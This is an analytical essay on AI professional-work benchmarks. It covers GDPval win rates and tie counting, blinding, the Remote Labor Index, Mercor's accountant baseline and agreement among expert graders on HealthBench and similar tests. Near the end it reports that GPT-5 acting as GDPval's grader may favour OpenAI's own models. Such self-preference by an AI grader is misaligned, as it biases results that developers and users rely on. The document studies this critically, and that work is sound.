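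Models did best on tasks that take a professional less than two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. A longer task has more parts to get wrong, and in 2025 a model usually had to get them all right on the first attempt, without a colleague reviewing a draft.

Moving from low to high reasoning effort raised win rates modestly, by up to 4.3 percentage points for o3 and 6.1 for GPT-5. Better prompting helped GPT-5 almost as much. At first, more than half of the PDFs it generated contained black squares where a character had failed to display, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had serious formatting errors. The researchers then wrote a general prompt telling the model to turn each page into an image, check it and fix any errors. The share of runs in which it made these checks rose from 15% to 97%. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with serious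 errors fell to 64%, and the win rate rose by 5 points.

Part of the professionals' lead in 2025 therefore came from faults in the models' files that anyone who opened them would have noticed. These faults matter, since a client who receives a report full of black squares will send it back. But a company can fix them, and so raise its model's win rate, without making the model any better at law or accounting.

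### Later scores and the counting of ties

OpenAI has reported GDPval results for several later models. The figures in the table come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), *Introducing GPT‑5.4* and *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). The Pro versions are more expensive and meant for harder work.

| Model | Date of score | Wins or ties | Pro version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | September 2025 | 38.8% | – |
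| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 70.9% | 74.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 83.0% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% | 82.3% |

In the April comparison, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 80.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 67.3%.

The series stops there. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the July launch announcement, gives results for GDPval-AA, a version graded by an AI model, but no win rate against professionals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch post for the next model, has long tables of results but no GDPval figure. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) called the omission odd, because OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence in terms of economically valuable work and its president was saying the era of such systems had begun.

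The rise from 38.8% to 84.9% in seven months is far too large to be chance variation in grading, but some of it comes from changes in the tools and settings the models ran with. GPT-5.2 had tools in ChatGPT that GPT-5 lacked, and OpenAI ran GPT-5.4 at a slightly higher reasoning effort than GPT-5.2. OpenAI had also trained an experimental version of GPT-5 to test whether its GDPval results would improve, and they did. Training for a benchmark can produce real skill, especially when the benchmark consists of real work, but the gain may be smaller on jobs less like GDPval tasks.

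Small differences between the later scores mean little. If OpenAI kept the 2025 design, GPT-5.5's score has a margin of error of about 2 to 5 points, and it leads GPT-5.4 by only 1.9. The Pro versions of both models scored lower than the ordinary ones, which would be strange if a point or two reflected a real difference in quality. The gap of almost 18 points between GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is well outside that margin.

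Ties also make a large difference. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI published the clear wins as well:

| Model | Clear wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.5% | 3.3% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 49.8% | 21.1% | 29.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 60.0% | 14.1% | 25.9% |

The "wins or ties" score rose by 32 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, but clear wins rose by only 14, so more than half of the improvement came from ties. Ties should become more common when two deliverables are closer in quality. Still, a sixfold increase in ties in less than three months is large, and a change in how graders recorded close calls would also produce more ties.

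A model equals a professional at a "wins or ties" rate somewhat above 50%, the figure people tend to use, because ties count in the model's favor. Suppose two professionals are equally good and 21% of their comparisons are ties. Each wins half of the remaining 79%, or 39.5%, so each has a "wins or ties" rate of 60.5%. By that standard, GPT-5.2's 70.9% is still above parity, but by about 10 points rather than 21.

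OpenAI also lists a "no ties" result, 61.0% for GPT-5.2, without defining it. Counting each tie as half a win would give 60.4%, so perhaps graders had to pick a winner and divided the close cases about evenly. The research group Epoch AI shows only wins by default on its GDPval page, with wins plus ties as an option. Its chart and an OpenAI announcement may therefore show quite different numbers for the same model, even though both are correct.

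The headline tables for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 combine wins and ties into one figure, which is 84.9% for GPT-5.5. If GPT-5.5 tied as often as GPT-5.2 did, it won outright about 64% of the time. If it tied as rarely as GPT-5 did, it won about 82% of the time. The combined figure therefore doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 beat the professionals in a modest majority of comparisons or a large one.

### The opponent and the disguise

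On each task, the model's work is compared with a single deliverable, made by the professional who wrote the request. That professional has an advantage because they know what they had in mind, including anything they forgot to put in the request, while the model has only the request. These professionals are also more experienced than most people in their occupations. OpenAI calls them "top industry professionals", so a model that loses to them narrowly might still beat the average accountant or property manager.

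The comparison can also favour the model. The author was a contractor working on a benchmark, with no client waiting and no job at stake, and some deliverables must be weaker than others. A model is compared with each weak deliverable nine times. Suppose a model beats careful work 50% of the time and careless work 90% of the time. The same model would have a win rate of 54% if a tenth of the professionals' deliverables were careless, and 62% if three tenths were.

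OpenAI could measure this effect by having a second professional do each task and entering that work in the same blind comparisons. The second professional's win rate against the first would be a baseline for the models' scores. Without it, readers can't tell how much of an 84.9% score reflects excellent AI work and how much reflects ordinary variation in human work.

A win rate also doesn't measure how much better or worse the model's work is on each task. A model that is slightly neater on 85 tasks and disastrously wrong on 15 gets the same score as one that is much better on 85 and slightly worse on 15, though an employer would want the second model and might not dare use the first.

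The comparisons are only partly blind. OpenAI removed models' names from the files but left the style and content alone, since otherwise graders would have been judging something the model had not produced. Patwardhan and colleagues admit that graders may have been able to guess which model they were grading. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Anyone who had graded a few of GPT-5's PDFs could probably also recognize them by their black squares.

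A grader who recognises AI work might mark it down out of distrust, as the clinicians in the Dutch study of discharge summaries may have done, or out of worry about their own job. Another might be impressed by how polished the work is for a machine. These reactions push the win rate in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is more common among GDPval's graders. OpenAI could learn more by asking graders, after each verdict, which deliverable they thought came from a model. The blinding would be working if they were right about half the time, which is no better than chance. If they were right 90% of the time, the comparison would not really be blind, and OpenAI could check whether the graders who guessed correctly had voted differently from the rest.

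Graders' ability to recognize AI work could also affect the trend in win rates. Broken files and missing attachments revealed which work came from early models. As those faults disappear, graders have fewer clues, so any prejudice against AI work should matter less and the win rate should rise a little for that reason alone. If graders instead favor AI work, the same change would hold the win rate down.

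### Asking whether a client would accept the work

The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests whether a client would pay for an AI system's work, rather than whether graders prefer it to another deliverable. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 with 240 freelance projects, such as product animations, architectural drawings and small video games. Evaluators compare the AI system's deliverable with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI system's version as the commissioned work. The share that passes is called the automation rate.

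The best system at launch, an AI agent called Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. GPT-5 had 1.7%, weeks after OpenAI had reported that it won or tied 38.8% of its GDPval comparisons. These results are from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since, but the gap between GPT-5's two scores needs explaining.

Some of the difference comes from the projects. The typical freelance project took a person more than 11 hours, compared with 5 hours for the typical task in GDPval's gold subset, and models did worse on longer tasks in GDPval. Many of the freelance projects also needed video, animation or 3D modelling, where the models of 2025 were weak. GDPval has some tasks like that, but many more that ask for a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides.

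The question also matters. Consider a client who has commissioned a 30-second animation from a freelancer and also has a model's version:

- The freelancer's animation is excellent. The model's is decent and usable. The model loses the comparison, but the client would have accepted its work.
- The freelancer's animation has the wrong logo. The model's has the right logo but stops after 20 seconds. The model may win the comparison, but the client would send both back.

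A model can score higher or lower when graders judge whether its work is acceptable than when they choose the work they prefer. GDPval has some evidence that it can score higher. OpenAI asked other experts to review comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, and their most common verdict was that its work was acceptable but not as good as the professional's. Asking about acceptance would have raised GPT-5's score on those tasks.

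The Remote Labor Index reports a much lower score than GDPval partly because its standard is more demanding. Evaluators judge the model's work against a complete professional job, and an animation that is 80% finished gets no partial credit. Like a pass-or-fail rubric, this standard suits work that nobody will fix afterwards. GDPval's comparison with a professional's work is not much better for someone who wants a first draft, since a draft can lose every comparison and still save hours of work.

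A fair test of how much the question matters would ask the same graders both questions about the same deliverables. Comparing the two benchmarks can't isolate the question's effect, because their tasks also differ. The comparison does show that "AI matches professionals on 39% of tasks" and "AI can do 2% of freelance projects" could both be accurate reports about GPT-5 in the autumn of 2025.

### Twelve accountants and a checklist

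GDPval uses the professional's deliverable as the standard for judging AI work, so the deliverable never gets its own score. Mercor, the company behind the APEX benchmarks, instead had people take a test designed for AI. Barton (2026), in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, reports that 12 licensed junior accountants, with an average of about five and a half years of experience, had a mean score of about 37% on tasks that leading models now complete perfectly.

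Each of the four tasks involved closing a company's books at the end of a month. The accountants had to find the right numbers in the company's files, do the calculations and hand in a table of results. Most of their attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours, and their accuracy ranged from zero to about 90%. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and finished each in under ten minutes. Mercor had planned to measure how much AI helps accountants, but the model made no mistakes on its own, so accountants using it could not have scored higher.

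The tasks are clearly harder than everyday accounting, where someone who scored 37% would soon lose their job. Mercor's task writers originally designed them to defeat AI models, with realistic requirements that are easy to miss. Errors also compound, so an accountant who overlooks one invoice at the start may get every later total wrong and lose the points for all of them. The task writers expected a junior accountant to score about 30% and a mid-level one about 55%, so the participants did slightly better than predicted.

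The accountants also had no colleagues to ask and no knowledge of the company from previous months. At work, a junior accountant who finds two conflicting figures can ask the person who entered them. One task author told Barton that "the conditions and the scoring are what drove the results". Barton agrees that the tasks suit what models do best, such as searching files and following detailed instructions, and that they leave out talking to clients and knowing what to ask.

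The result is still notable because searching files for the right number is a large part of a junior accountant's job, and even the best participant did worse than the model. Scores on the same tasks also rose quickly, from close to zero for GPT-4o to above the accountants' average for o3 in spring 2025 and about 69% for GPT-5.

GPT-5 did nearly twice as well as Mercor's accountants but lost most of its comparisons with GDPval's professionals. The GDPval professionals were more senior and had written their own tasks. They also won many comparisons because their work was better presented or followed the request more closely. Presentation matters little on Mercor's test, where a plain table with the right numbers gets full marks.

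The study was small, with twelve people and four tasks, and the tasks were simplified versions of those in a harder benchmark. The full benchmark has 100 tasks, and the highest score listed in Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* is 71.5%, so it would be wrong even by Mercor's own figures to say that AI scores 100% at accounting. *Introducing the AI Productivity Index for Accounting* (Kern, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) says the full tasks require a model to reconcile conflicting files and carry its conclusions through many steps.

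Mercor also has a commercial interest. It sells expert-made tasks to AI developers, and it built the accounting benchmark with Ramp, a company that makes an AI platform for accountants. Barton concludes that benchmarks should move on to work that no single person could do. Such tasks take many experts and tens of hours to build, and they are the sort of thing Mercor offers. To his credit, he sets out most of the objections himself and says the company considered not publishing because people might misread the results. A university accounting department could easily repeat the study, ideally including some accountants with 14 years of experience.

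## How far experts agree with one another

A GDPval verdict depends partly on which expert gives it, whereas Mercor could mark its accountants' figures right or wrong. Patwardhan and colleagues found that GDPval's experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. Much of that agreement could occur without shared judgment, since two people tossing coins agree half the time, and two people who approve of nearly everything agree far more often than that.

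### Raw agreement, kappa and macro F1

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two graders give the same verdict. Cohen's kappa, the most common chance-corrected measure, compares it with the agreement they would reach by guessing at their usual rates:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much raters agree beyond what chance would produce. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. In an example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), two raters agree on 90 of 100 items, but chance alone would produce agreement on 82. Chance agreement is that high if each rater passes 90 of the items, because they would both pass an item 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both fail it 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 −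 0.82), or 0.44.

Medical benchmarks with "met" and "not met" verdicts often use macro F1 instead. It starts with a separate score for each kind of verdict:

F1 for "met" = 2 × (cases both graders call met) ÷ (2 × cases both call met + disagreements)

The F1 score for "not met" works the same way, and macro F1 is the average of the two. If a careful physician marks 77 of 100 criteria as met, and a colleague marks all 100 as met without reading anything, their raw agreement is 77%. The F1 for "met" is 154/177, or 0.87, but the F1 for "not met" is zero, so macro F1 is only 0.44. Kappa is zero.

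### GDPval's 71%

GDPval's graders can call a tie, so their verdicts can be close without matching. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore turn each verdict into a number: 1 if the grader prefers the model's deliverable, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the grader prefers the professional's. If two graders give verdicts H1 and H2, then

agreement = 1 − |H1 − H2|

Agreement between two graders is scored as 1 if their verdicts are identical, 0.5 if one is a win and the other a tie, and 0 if one is a win and the other a loss. Average agreement over all pairs of graders was 70.8%.

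Patwardhan and colleagues don't report kappa, which they consider less suitable for ordered verdicts like these. However, a weighted version of kappa also gives partial credit for near misses. *MedSkillAudit* (2026), a study of add-on skills for AI medical research agents, used it to measure agreement between two experts who sorted 75 skills into ranked categories. The experts chose the same category for 28 skills, and their weighted kappa was 0.27.

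The same correction for GDPval requires the graders' overall split of verdicts. Suppose they prefer the model 40% of the time, call a tie 10% of the time and prefer the professional 50% of the time. Two graders guessing at those rates would lose agreement in three ways:

- One says win and the other loss: 2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.40, at a full point each, costs 0.40.
- One says win and the other tie: 2 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.08, at half a point each, costs 0.04.
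- One says tie and the other loss: 2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.10, at half a point each, costs 0.05.

The total expected disagreement is 0.49, so guessing alone gives 51% agreement. Corrected for chance, agreement is (0.708 − 0.51) ÷ 0.49, or about 0.40. This assumes a particular split of wins, ties and losses, but the split OpenAI later published for GPT-5 gives a similar result, with chance agreement of 53% and a corrected figure of 0.37.

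A bigger problem is that the 70.8% pools weak models with strong ones. GPT-4o won or tied only 12.5% of its comparisons, so two graders would usually agree about its work just because both preferred the professional's. Suppose graders have no shared opinion about individual deliverables. Each prefers a weak model's work to the professional's 10% of the time and a strong model's 50% of the time, at random and without ties. They agree 82% of the time on the weak model and 50% on the strong one, or 66% on average. The pooled win rate is 30%, which implies chance agreement of 58%, so kappa is 0.19. It is above zero only because both graders prefer the weak model's work less often.

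Patwardhan and colleagues report that raw agreement was highest for the weaker models, so it must have been below average for at least some of the strong ones. With chance agreement close to 51% for strong models, agreement corrected for chance was probably under 0.40 for those with below-average raw agreement.

Experts who reviewed, for OpenAI, comparisons that GPT-5 had lost judged the model's work to be better in about 23% of their ratings. This is another indication of how firm the original verdicts are.

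### What HealthBench's physicians disagree about

OpenAI also released the verdicts that physicians gave when it tested HealthBench's model grader. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed all 60,896 verdicts, which came from 186 physicians. They cover 29,511 cases, each consisting of one criterion applied to one reply. About 94% of cases had exactly two graders, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of all cases.

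Pairs of physicians agreed about 78% of the time. But they marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two physicians guessing at that rate would agree 0.77² + 0.23², or 64.6%, of the time. Correcting for this chance agreement gives a kappa of about (0.78 − 0.646) ÷ 0.354, or 0.38. A grader who marked every criterion as met would agree with the physicians 77% of the time, almost as often as they agree with one another. The gap is wider in macro F1, where two physicians who each mark 77 of 100 criteria as met and agree on 78 verdicts score 0.69 and this grader scores 0.44. Borgohain and Mariathas give physician macro F1 scores of 0.57 to 0.73 across HealthBench's themes.

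All these verdicts concern HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria, so physicians can evidently agree that a reply should mention emergency care and still disagree about whether a particular reply does so clearly enough.

Borgohain and Mariathas then asked what the variation in met-or-not verdicts comes from.

| Source | Share of variation | What a large share would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Which physician graded | 2.4% | Some physicians are lenient and others strict |
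| Which criterion applied | 15.8% | Some criteria are easy to meet and others hard |
| Everything else | 81.8% | The verdict depends on the reply, on how this grader reacts to it, or on the day |

The small share for physicians rules out a few harsh or careless graders as the cause of the disagreement. Removing the votes of seven physicians who graded unusually lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. The criterion also matters less to disagreement than its share suggests. It helps predict whether a reply will pass but explains only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagree.

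Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8% to pattern noise and occasion noise, terms from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors. Pattern noise is a grader's particular reaction to a particular case. For example, a doctor who once missed a case of sepsis might grade fever cases strictly and everything else leniently. Occasion noise is the difference between the verdicts a grader would give the same case today and next week.

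That reading overstates the noise. The statistical model has no separate term for the reply, so the 81.8% also includes real differences in whether replies meet a criterion. The kappa of 0.38 gives a rough estimate of the size of those differences. Two physicians grading one case see the same criterion and the same reply, so about 38% of the variation comes from things they both respond to. The criterion accounts for about 16 of those 38 points, which leaves about 22 for real differences between replies. Subtracting those 22 from the 81.8 leaves roughly 60 points of true disagreement, still by far the largest share.

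Borgohain and Mariathas found almost nothing that predicted when physicians would disagree. No two medical specialties differed reliably in how often physicians disagreed. Reply length had no clear effect, and a model given a numerical representation of the full text predicted disagreement no better than guessing. Physicians grading within their own specialty disagreed as often as others, but this was a weak test because the researchers had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases they graded.

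The quality of the reply is one of two factors that did help a little to explain disagreement. Physicians split on 38.5% of cases where the reply's pass rate was below half, and on 1.9% where it was above 94%. Part of this gap is arithmetic, since a reply that everyone passes can't produce a split. A smaller effect remained when the researchers left the verdict in question out of their measure of quality. In their fitted curve, disagreement peaks at middling quality, which suggests that physicians agree about clearly good and clearly bad replies and split on borderline ones. The evidence is stronger for good replies, because the lowest group mixes terrible replies with mediocre ones.

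The other is missing information. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled HealthBench conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained:

| Conversation | Physicians split | Odds compared with no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% of cases | – |
| Only real medical uncertainty | 13.4% | 1.01 times |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% | 2.55 times |

Real medical uncertainty makes no difference to how far physicians agree. When the evidence on a treatment is mixed, they can easily agree that a good reply says so. But if someone asks, without naming the drug, whether they can take another tablet, one physician may accept general advice about reading the label, while another may fail any reply that doesn't first ask which drug it is.

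A criterion that says exactly when a reply must ask for missing details before it advises might reduce disagreement. This might work better than adding the details to the conversations, which would spoil the ones meant to test whether a model notices a gap. The gain would still be limited, because the uncertainty labels explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement.

### How this compares with other expert judgements

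*ClinConsensus* compares the verdicts of two separate groups of physicians. One had 90 members, 80 of them residents (doctors still in specialist training). The other was more senior, with 45 physicians and no residents. Both groups graded replies by the same 11 models to the same 250 cases, using 30 criteria per case, giving 82,500 pairs of verdicts. Agreement between the groups, measured by macro F1, averaged 0.772 and ranged from 0.706 for replies by Kimi K2.5 to 0.837 for replies by DeepSeek V3.2.

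The two groups of ClinConsensus physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3% of criteria as met, so they would have agreed about 50% of the time by chance. At rates so close to half, a macro F1 of 0.772 implies raw agreement of about 77% and a kappa of about 0.54. HealthBench's physicians had nearly the same raw agreement but a much lower kappa. The ClinConsensus physicians may not have been better graders, though, because checkers worked alongside the annotators in both groups.

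Experts can also agree much less on one model's replies than on another's. On a case about a diabetic patient with dizziness, chest tightness and high blood pressure, the two groups' agreement, measured by macro F1, was 0.921 for Grok 4.1 Fast's reply and 0.253 for Claude Opus 4.6's. Claude's reply was medically plausible, but it gave general advice where the criteria required specifics, such as when the patient should seek emergency care. Some physicians gave credit for advice that was only implied and others did not, so the score of a model that writes this way depends more on who grades it.

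Doctors also disagree in ordinary practice. In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015), 115 American pathologists each read 60 breast biopsies. Their diagnoses matched those of an expert panel 75.3% of the time overall, with 96% agreement on invasive cancer but only 48% on atypia, a condition between harmless and cancerous. With four possible diagnoses, chance would have produced a match only 28% of the time, so the published counts give a kappa of about 0.66.

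| What the experts judged | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval deliverables | 71% | 51% (assumed split) | 0.40 |
| HealthBench replies | 78% | 65% | 0.38 |
| Chinese medical replies | 77% | 50% | 0.54 |
| Breast biopsies | 75% | 28% | 0.66 |

The raw figures are all within seven points of one another, but the corrected ones differ by more. The biopsy figure is not fully comparable with the others, because Elmore and colleagues compared each pathologist with a panel's agreed diagnosis, which is usually easier to match than another individual's. On the other hand, AHRQ PSNet's *Diagnostic concordance among pathologists interpreting breast biopsy specimens*, a US government summary of the study, points out that the researchers chose difficult specimens. Pathologists therefore probably agree more often in daily work. The people who grade AI replies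 seem to agree less than pathologists do, but enough for their verdicts to have some value.

Much higher agreement is possible. On *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks for AI agents, human raters agreed on 99.8% of verdicts about individual criteria, compared with roughly 58% expected by chance. Presumably those criteria leave little to judgement. A benchmark designer could reach that level in medicine by asking only whether a reply contains a certain phone number, but the score would be a poor measure of whether the reply was good.

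### Error or a difference in standards

One explanation for disagreement between graders is that some made mistakes because they were tired, missed a sentence or read a criterion carelessly. If so, they would all have reached the same verdict with enough care.

Pathologists may disagree with one another on borderline biopsies largely because their own diagnoses are inconsistent. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites a study in which pathologists reread biopsies they had diagnosed six months earlier. They repeated their own diagnosis 92% of the time for invasive cancer but only 53% of the time for atypia. The latter figure is barely higher than the 48% match with the expert panel in the study by Elmore and colleagues.

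If disagreement is error, the remedy is to average more graders, because independent errors tend to cancel out. If one grader's reliability is r, a standard formula gives the reliability of the average of k graders:

reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

*A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) reports a reliability of 0.57 for a single expert rater and 0.73 for the average of two, as the formula predicts. By the same formula, averaging three physicians' grades would raise HealthBench's 0.38 to about 0.65, and averaging five would raise it to about 0.75. GDPval's three graders per deliverable would raise its 0.40 to about 0.67. More graders would increase reliability further, but they are expensive.

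The other view is that experts disagree because they hold different but reasonable standards. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), Jafari, Rust and colleagues had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI replies to invented mental health messages. The psychiatrists had similar training and used the same eight-factor rubric, but their inter-rater reliability ranged from only 0.09 to 0.30 across the factors. They disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm, where agreement seems most important, and least about replies on ADHD.

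The disagreements were also systematic. On some factors, one psychiatrist's average rating was as much as 1.69 points above another's on a five-point scale. In interviews, each explained a coherent approach. One put safety first, another wanted above all to keep the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to the person's culture. If someone mentions self-harm and asks not to be lectured, a psychiatrist who puts safety first may want the reply to open with a crisis line, while a colleague may worry that this will end the conversation. If they rated such a reply 5 and 1, the average of 3 would suggest it was mediocre, though neither psychiatrist thought so.

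Jafari and colleagues conclude that a larger panel can't resolve disagreements like this. That seems right. More psychiatrists would produce a steadier average, but the average would still depend on how many from each school the researchers happened to recruit.

Jafari and colleagues have stronger evidence that their three psychiatrists disagreed than that they applied different standards. With only three raters, a difference between clinical philosophies looks the same as a difference between personalities, and people asked to explain their ratings afterwards can usually find a principle to justify them. Among HealthBench's 186 physicians, personal strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation, which suggests that consistent personal differences matter less there than they did for the three psychiatrists. This doesn't refute Jafari and colleagues, because a clinical philosophy is less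 likely to affect the answer to a yes-or-no question about one behaviour than a five-point rating of a whole factor.

Having physicians grade the same replies twice, a few weeks apart, could roughly separate the two explanations. If they contradict themselves about as often as they contradict their colleagues, most of the disagreement is error. If each physician gives the same verdict twice but still differs from the others, they probably hold different standards. No physician in the HealthBench data graded the same case twice, so this comparison isn't possible yet. Borgohain and Mariathas think physicians' inconsistency with themselves, called occasion noise, might account for 20% to 40% of the variation their analysis left unexplained, but they base that guess on pathology.

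Whether experts disagree because of oversights or because they hold different standards matters for adjudication, in which they discuss a disputed case until they settle on one verdict. Discussion should find oversights, but if the experts hold different standards, the verdict may just reflect who argued best. Elmore and colleagues' three panel members independently agreed on 180 of the 240 biopsies and resolved the other 60 through discussion, with four full-day meetings in all. Elmore and colleagues acknowledge that there is no evidence that the panel's diagnoses predict patients' outcomes any better than the other pathologists' diagnoses do.

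When experts apply different standards, a benchmark should report how their opinions vary instead of a single score. A hospital learns more from "seven of ten psychiatrists would accept this reply" than from a score of 3.4, and it can ask what the other three objected to. A benchmark could also publish a separate score for each standard, so that a crisis service and a counselling app could each use the one that suits its work.

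Benchmarks can use different policies for different cases. The pathologists in Elmore and colleagues' study could often tell when a diagnosis was uncertain. They matched the panel 82% of the time when they didn't want a second opinion and 63% of the time when they did. Software could not predict disagreement from the text of HealthBench cases, but the graders might be able to. They could flag their doubtful verdicts, and only those cases would go to more graders. If the extra verdicts were still divided, the benchmark could report the division.

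### Why noisy verdicts can still rank models

A benchmark can rank models well even when its individual verdicts are unreliable. If experts prefer model A's work to model B's 60% of the time, a single verdict is for the wrong model 40% of the time. The majority of 25 independent verdicts is for the wrong model about 15% of the time, and the majority of 400 almost never is.

In *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 105 computer science researchers made more than 6,000 blind pairwise comparisons between research ideas written by AI systems. When two researchers judged the same pair for overall quality, they agreed only 56.8% of the time, though they had four possible verdicts to choose from, including "both bad". A chance-corrected measure of agreement was 0.61. Correcting for chance can't raise the figure if both measures define agreement in the same way, so they probably treat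 ties differently.

Chen and colleagues then rebuilt the ranking 200 times, each time with a random half of the researchers. The new rankings had an average correlation of 0.98 with the full one, where 1 means an identical order. This somewhat exaggerates how stable the ranking is, since each half's votes also count towards the full ranking. A high correlation is also easier to get when the systems differ widely in quality, and it doesn't mean the order of closely ranked systems is right.

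A strict physician who takes ten points off every model, or a lenient one who adds ten, changes all the scores but not their order. HealthBench scores are therefore a safer basis for saying that one model beats another than for saying that a model's answers are 57% of the way to perfect.

Averaging fails when graders share a bias that favours one model. Suppose experts would prefer model A's work to model B's 52% of the time on its merits, but they all favour long answers and B's are longer. This bias lowers A's share to 46%. Adding graders then makes the wrong result more likely. A panel of 25 would pick A about a third of the time, and a panel of 1,000 would pick A less than 1% of the time.

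Agreement statistics can't detect a bias that all the graders share, and may even improve because of it, since graders who all like long answers will agree more often. Leaving out one grader at a time can't detect it either. In the audiology study, the AI's advantage held whichever rater the researchers removed, so no single rater caused it, but the raters could still have shared a preference.

To test for a bias that experts share, researchers have to change the work being graded. They could add two paragraphs of harmless padding to a reply, then give the original and padded versions to different groups of physicians. If the padded version gets better verdicts, the physicians are rewarding length, even if they agree closely with one another.

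## Experiments that put AI models in the grader's place

An AI model can replace an expert in marking one criterion, choosing between two deliverables, or ranking a group of models, and it may do one of these jobs well and another badly. Noisy verdicts, whether from experts or an AI model, can still produce the right ranking, but a grader that gets only a tenth of its verdicts wrong can produce the wrong one if most of its errors favor one company's models.

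### Marking one criterion

When OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's HealthBench verdicts with physicians' verdicts, the model's macro F1 was 0.709. The physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against one another, depending on the theme, so by this measure GPT-4.1 grades about as well as a physician. On LexRubric, a benchmark of Chinese legal work, a model grader agreed with experts on 79% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.59. The kappa among HealthBench's physicians was about 0.38, but LexRubric's small, separate points probably leave less to interpretation.

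HealthBench's criteria are still hard for newer models to mark. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) gave about 800 HealthBench cases to five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, and compared the models' majority verdict with the physicians'. Macro F1 ranged from 0.62 to 0.69, depending on the instructions. Han and Kim left out cases on which the physicians tied. Because nearly every HealthBench case has just two physicians, the physicians agreed on almost all the remaining cases.

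Those ought to be the easy cases. Part of the explanation is that most of them are passes. HealthBench's agreement rates imply that when two physicians agree, about 85 times in 100 they agree that the reply meets the criterion. A grader that caught 8 of the 15 failures and wrongly failed 11 of the 85 passes would agree with the physicians 82% of the time, but its macro F1 would be 0.68 and it would miss almost half of the bad replies.

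The five models ran at or near their lowest reasoning settings and graded a different sample from GPT-4.1's, so their lower scores don't show that newer models grade worse. The instructions also affected the scores. OpenAI's official grading prompt gave the lowest macro F1 of the six versions Han and Kim tried, 0.06 below the plain guideline on the same cases, even though it has the model explain before giving a verdict.

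How accurate a grader needs to be also depends on how the benchmark combines its verdicts. If a grader wrongly fails 2% of the criteria that a reply meets, a HealthBench score falls by about two points. The same error rate would distort scores far more on Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work that the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis runs with tasks from the legal AI company Harvey. Its rubrics have a median of 55 criteria, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, and the headline score gives no partial credit. If the errors are random, a perfect deliverable has a 33% chance (0.98^55) of passing all 55 criteria.

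Harvey LAB-AA's three model graders don't solve this problem, because the score is the share of graders that passed every criterion. A perfect deliverable would still average 33%. If the graders voted on each criterion separately, it would pass 94% of the time. Real errors are less random than these figures assume. Graders tend to go wrong on the same few awkward criteria, so their errors affect fewer deliverables. Still, a pass-or-fail benchmark needs a much more accurate grader than a benchmark that averages results across criteria.

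### Choosing between two deliverables

GDPval's automated grader, based on GPT-5, receives the request, the reference files, two deliverables and a rubric, and picks the better deliverable. Patwardhan and colleagues ran it over the gold subset three times and found that it agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. With the split of verdicts assumed earlier, guessing would produce 51% agreement, so chance-corrected agreement is about 0.30 for the grader and 0.40 for the experts.

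The 65.7% average excludes 12 of the 220 tasks. The grader has no internet access, so it cannot check a task such as finding and downloading music. It can run only Python, which rules out three software development tasks. It lacks some fonts, so a professional's document may look worse than it did on the professional's computer. It also handles sounds other than speech poorly, so its verdicts reveal little about how well AI edits sound. Even random verdicts on the 12 tasks would lower the average by less than a point.

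The grader also agreed less with experts on the more capable OpenAI models. Experts also agree less with one another about capable models, but the grader came closest to the experts' level on other companies' models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to earlier evidence that models often favour their own answers, a tendency called self-preference. This is plausible, since the grader is an OpenAI model. But an agreement rate can't confirm it, because the rate would fall just as much if the grader were too harsh on GPT-5. The direct test is to compare the win rates that the grader and the experts give GPT-5.

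Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider the automated grader "a full substitute" for experts, but they did use a model as a grader while improving GPT-5's prompts. They had GPT-5 choose the best of four of its own submissions for each task. Because GPT-5 had produced all four, a general preference for its own work gave none of them an advantage.

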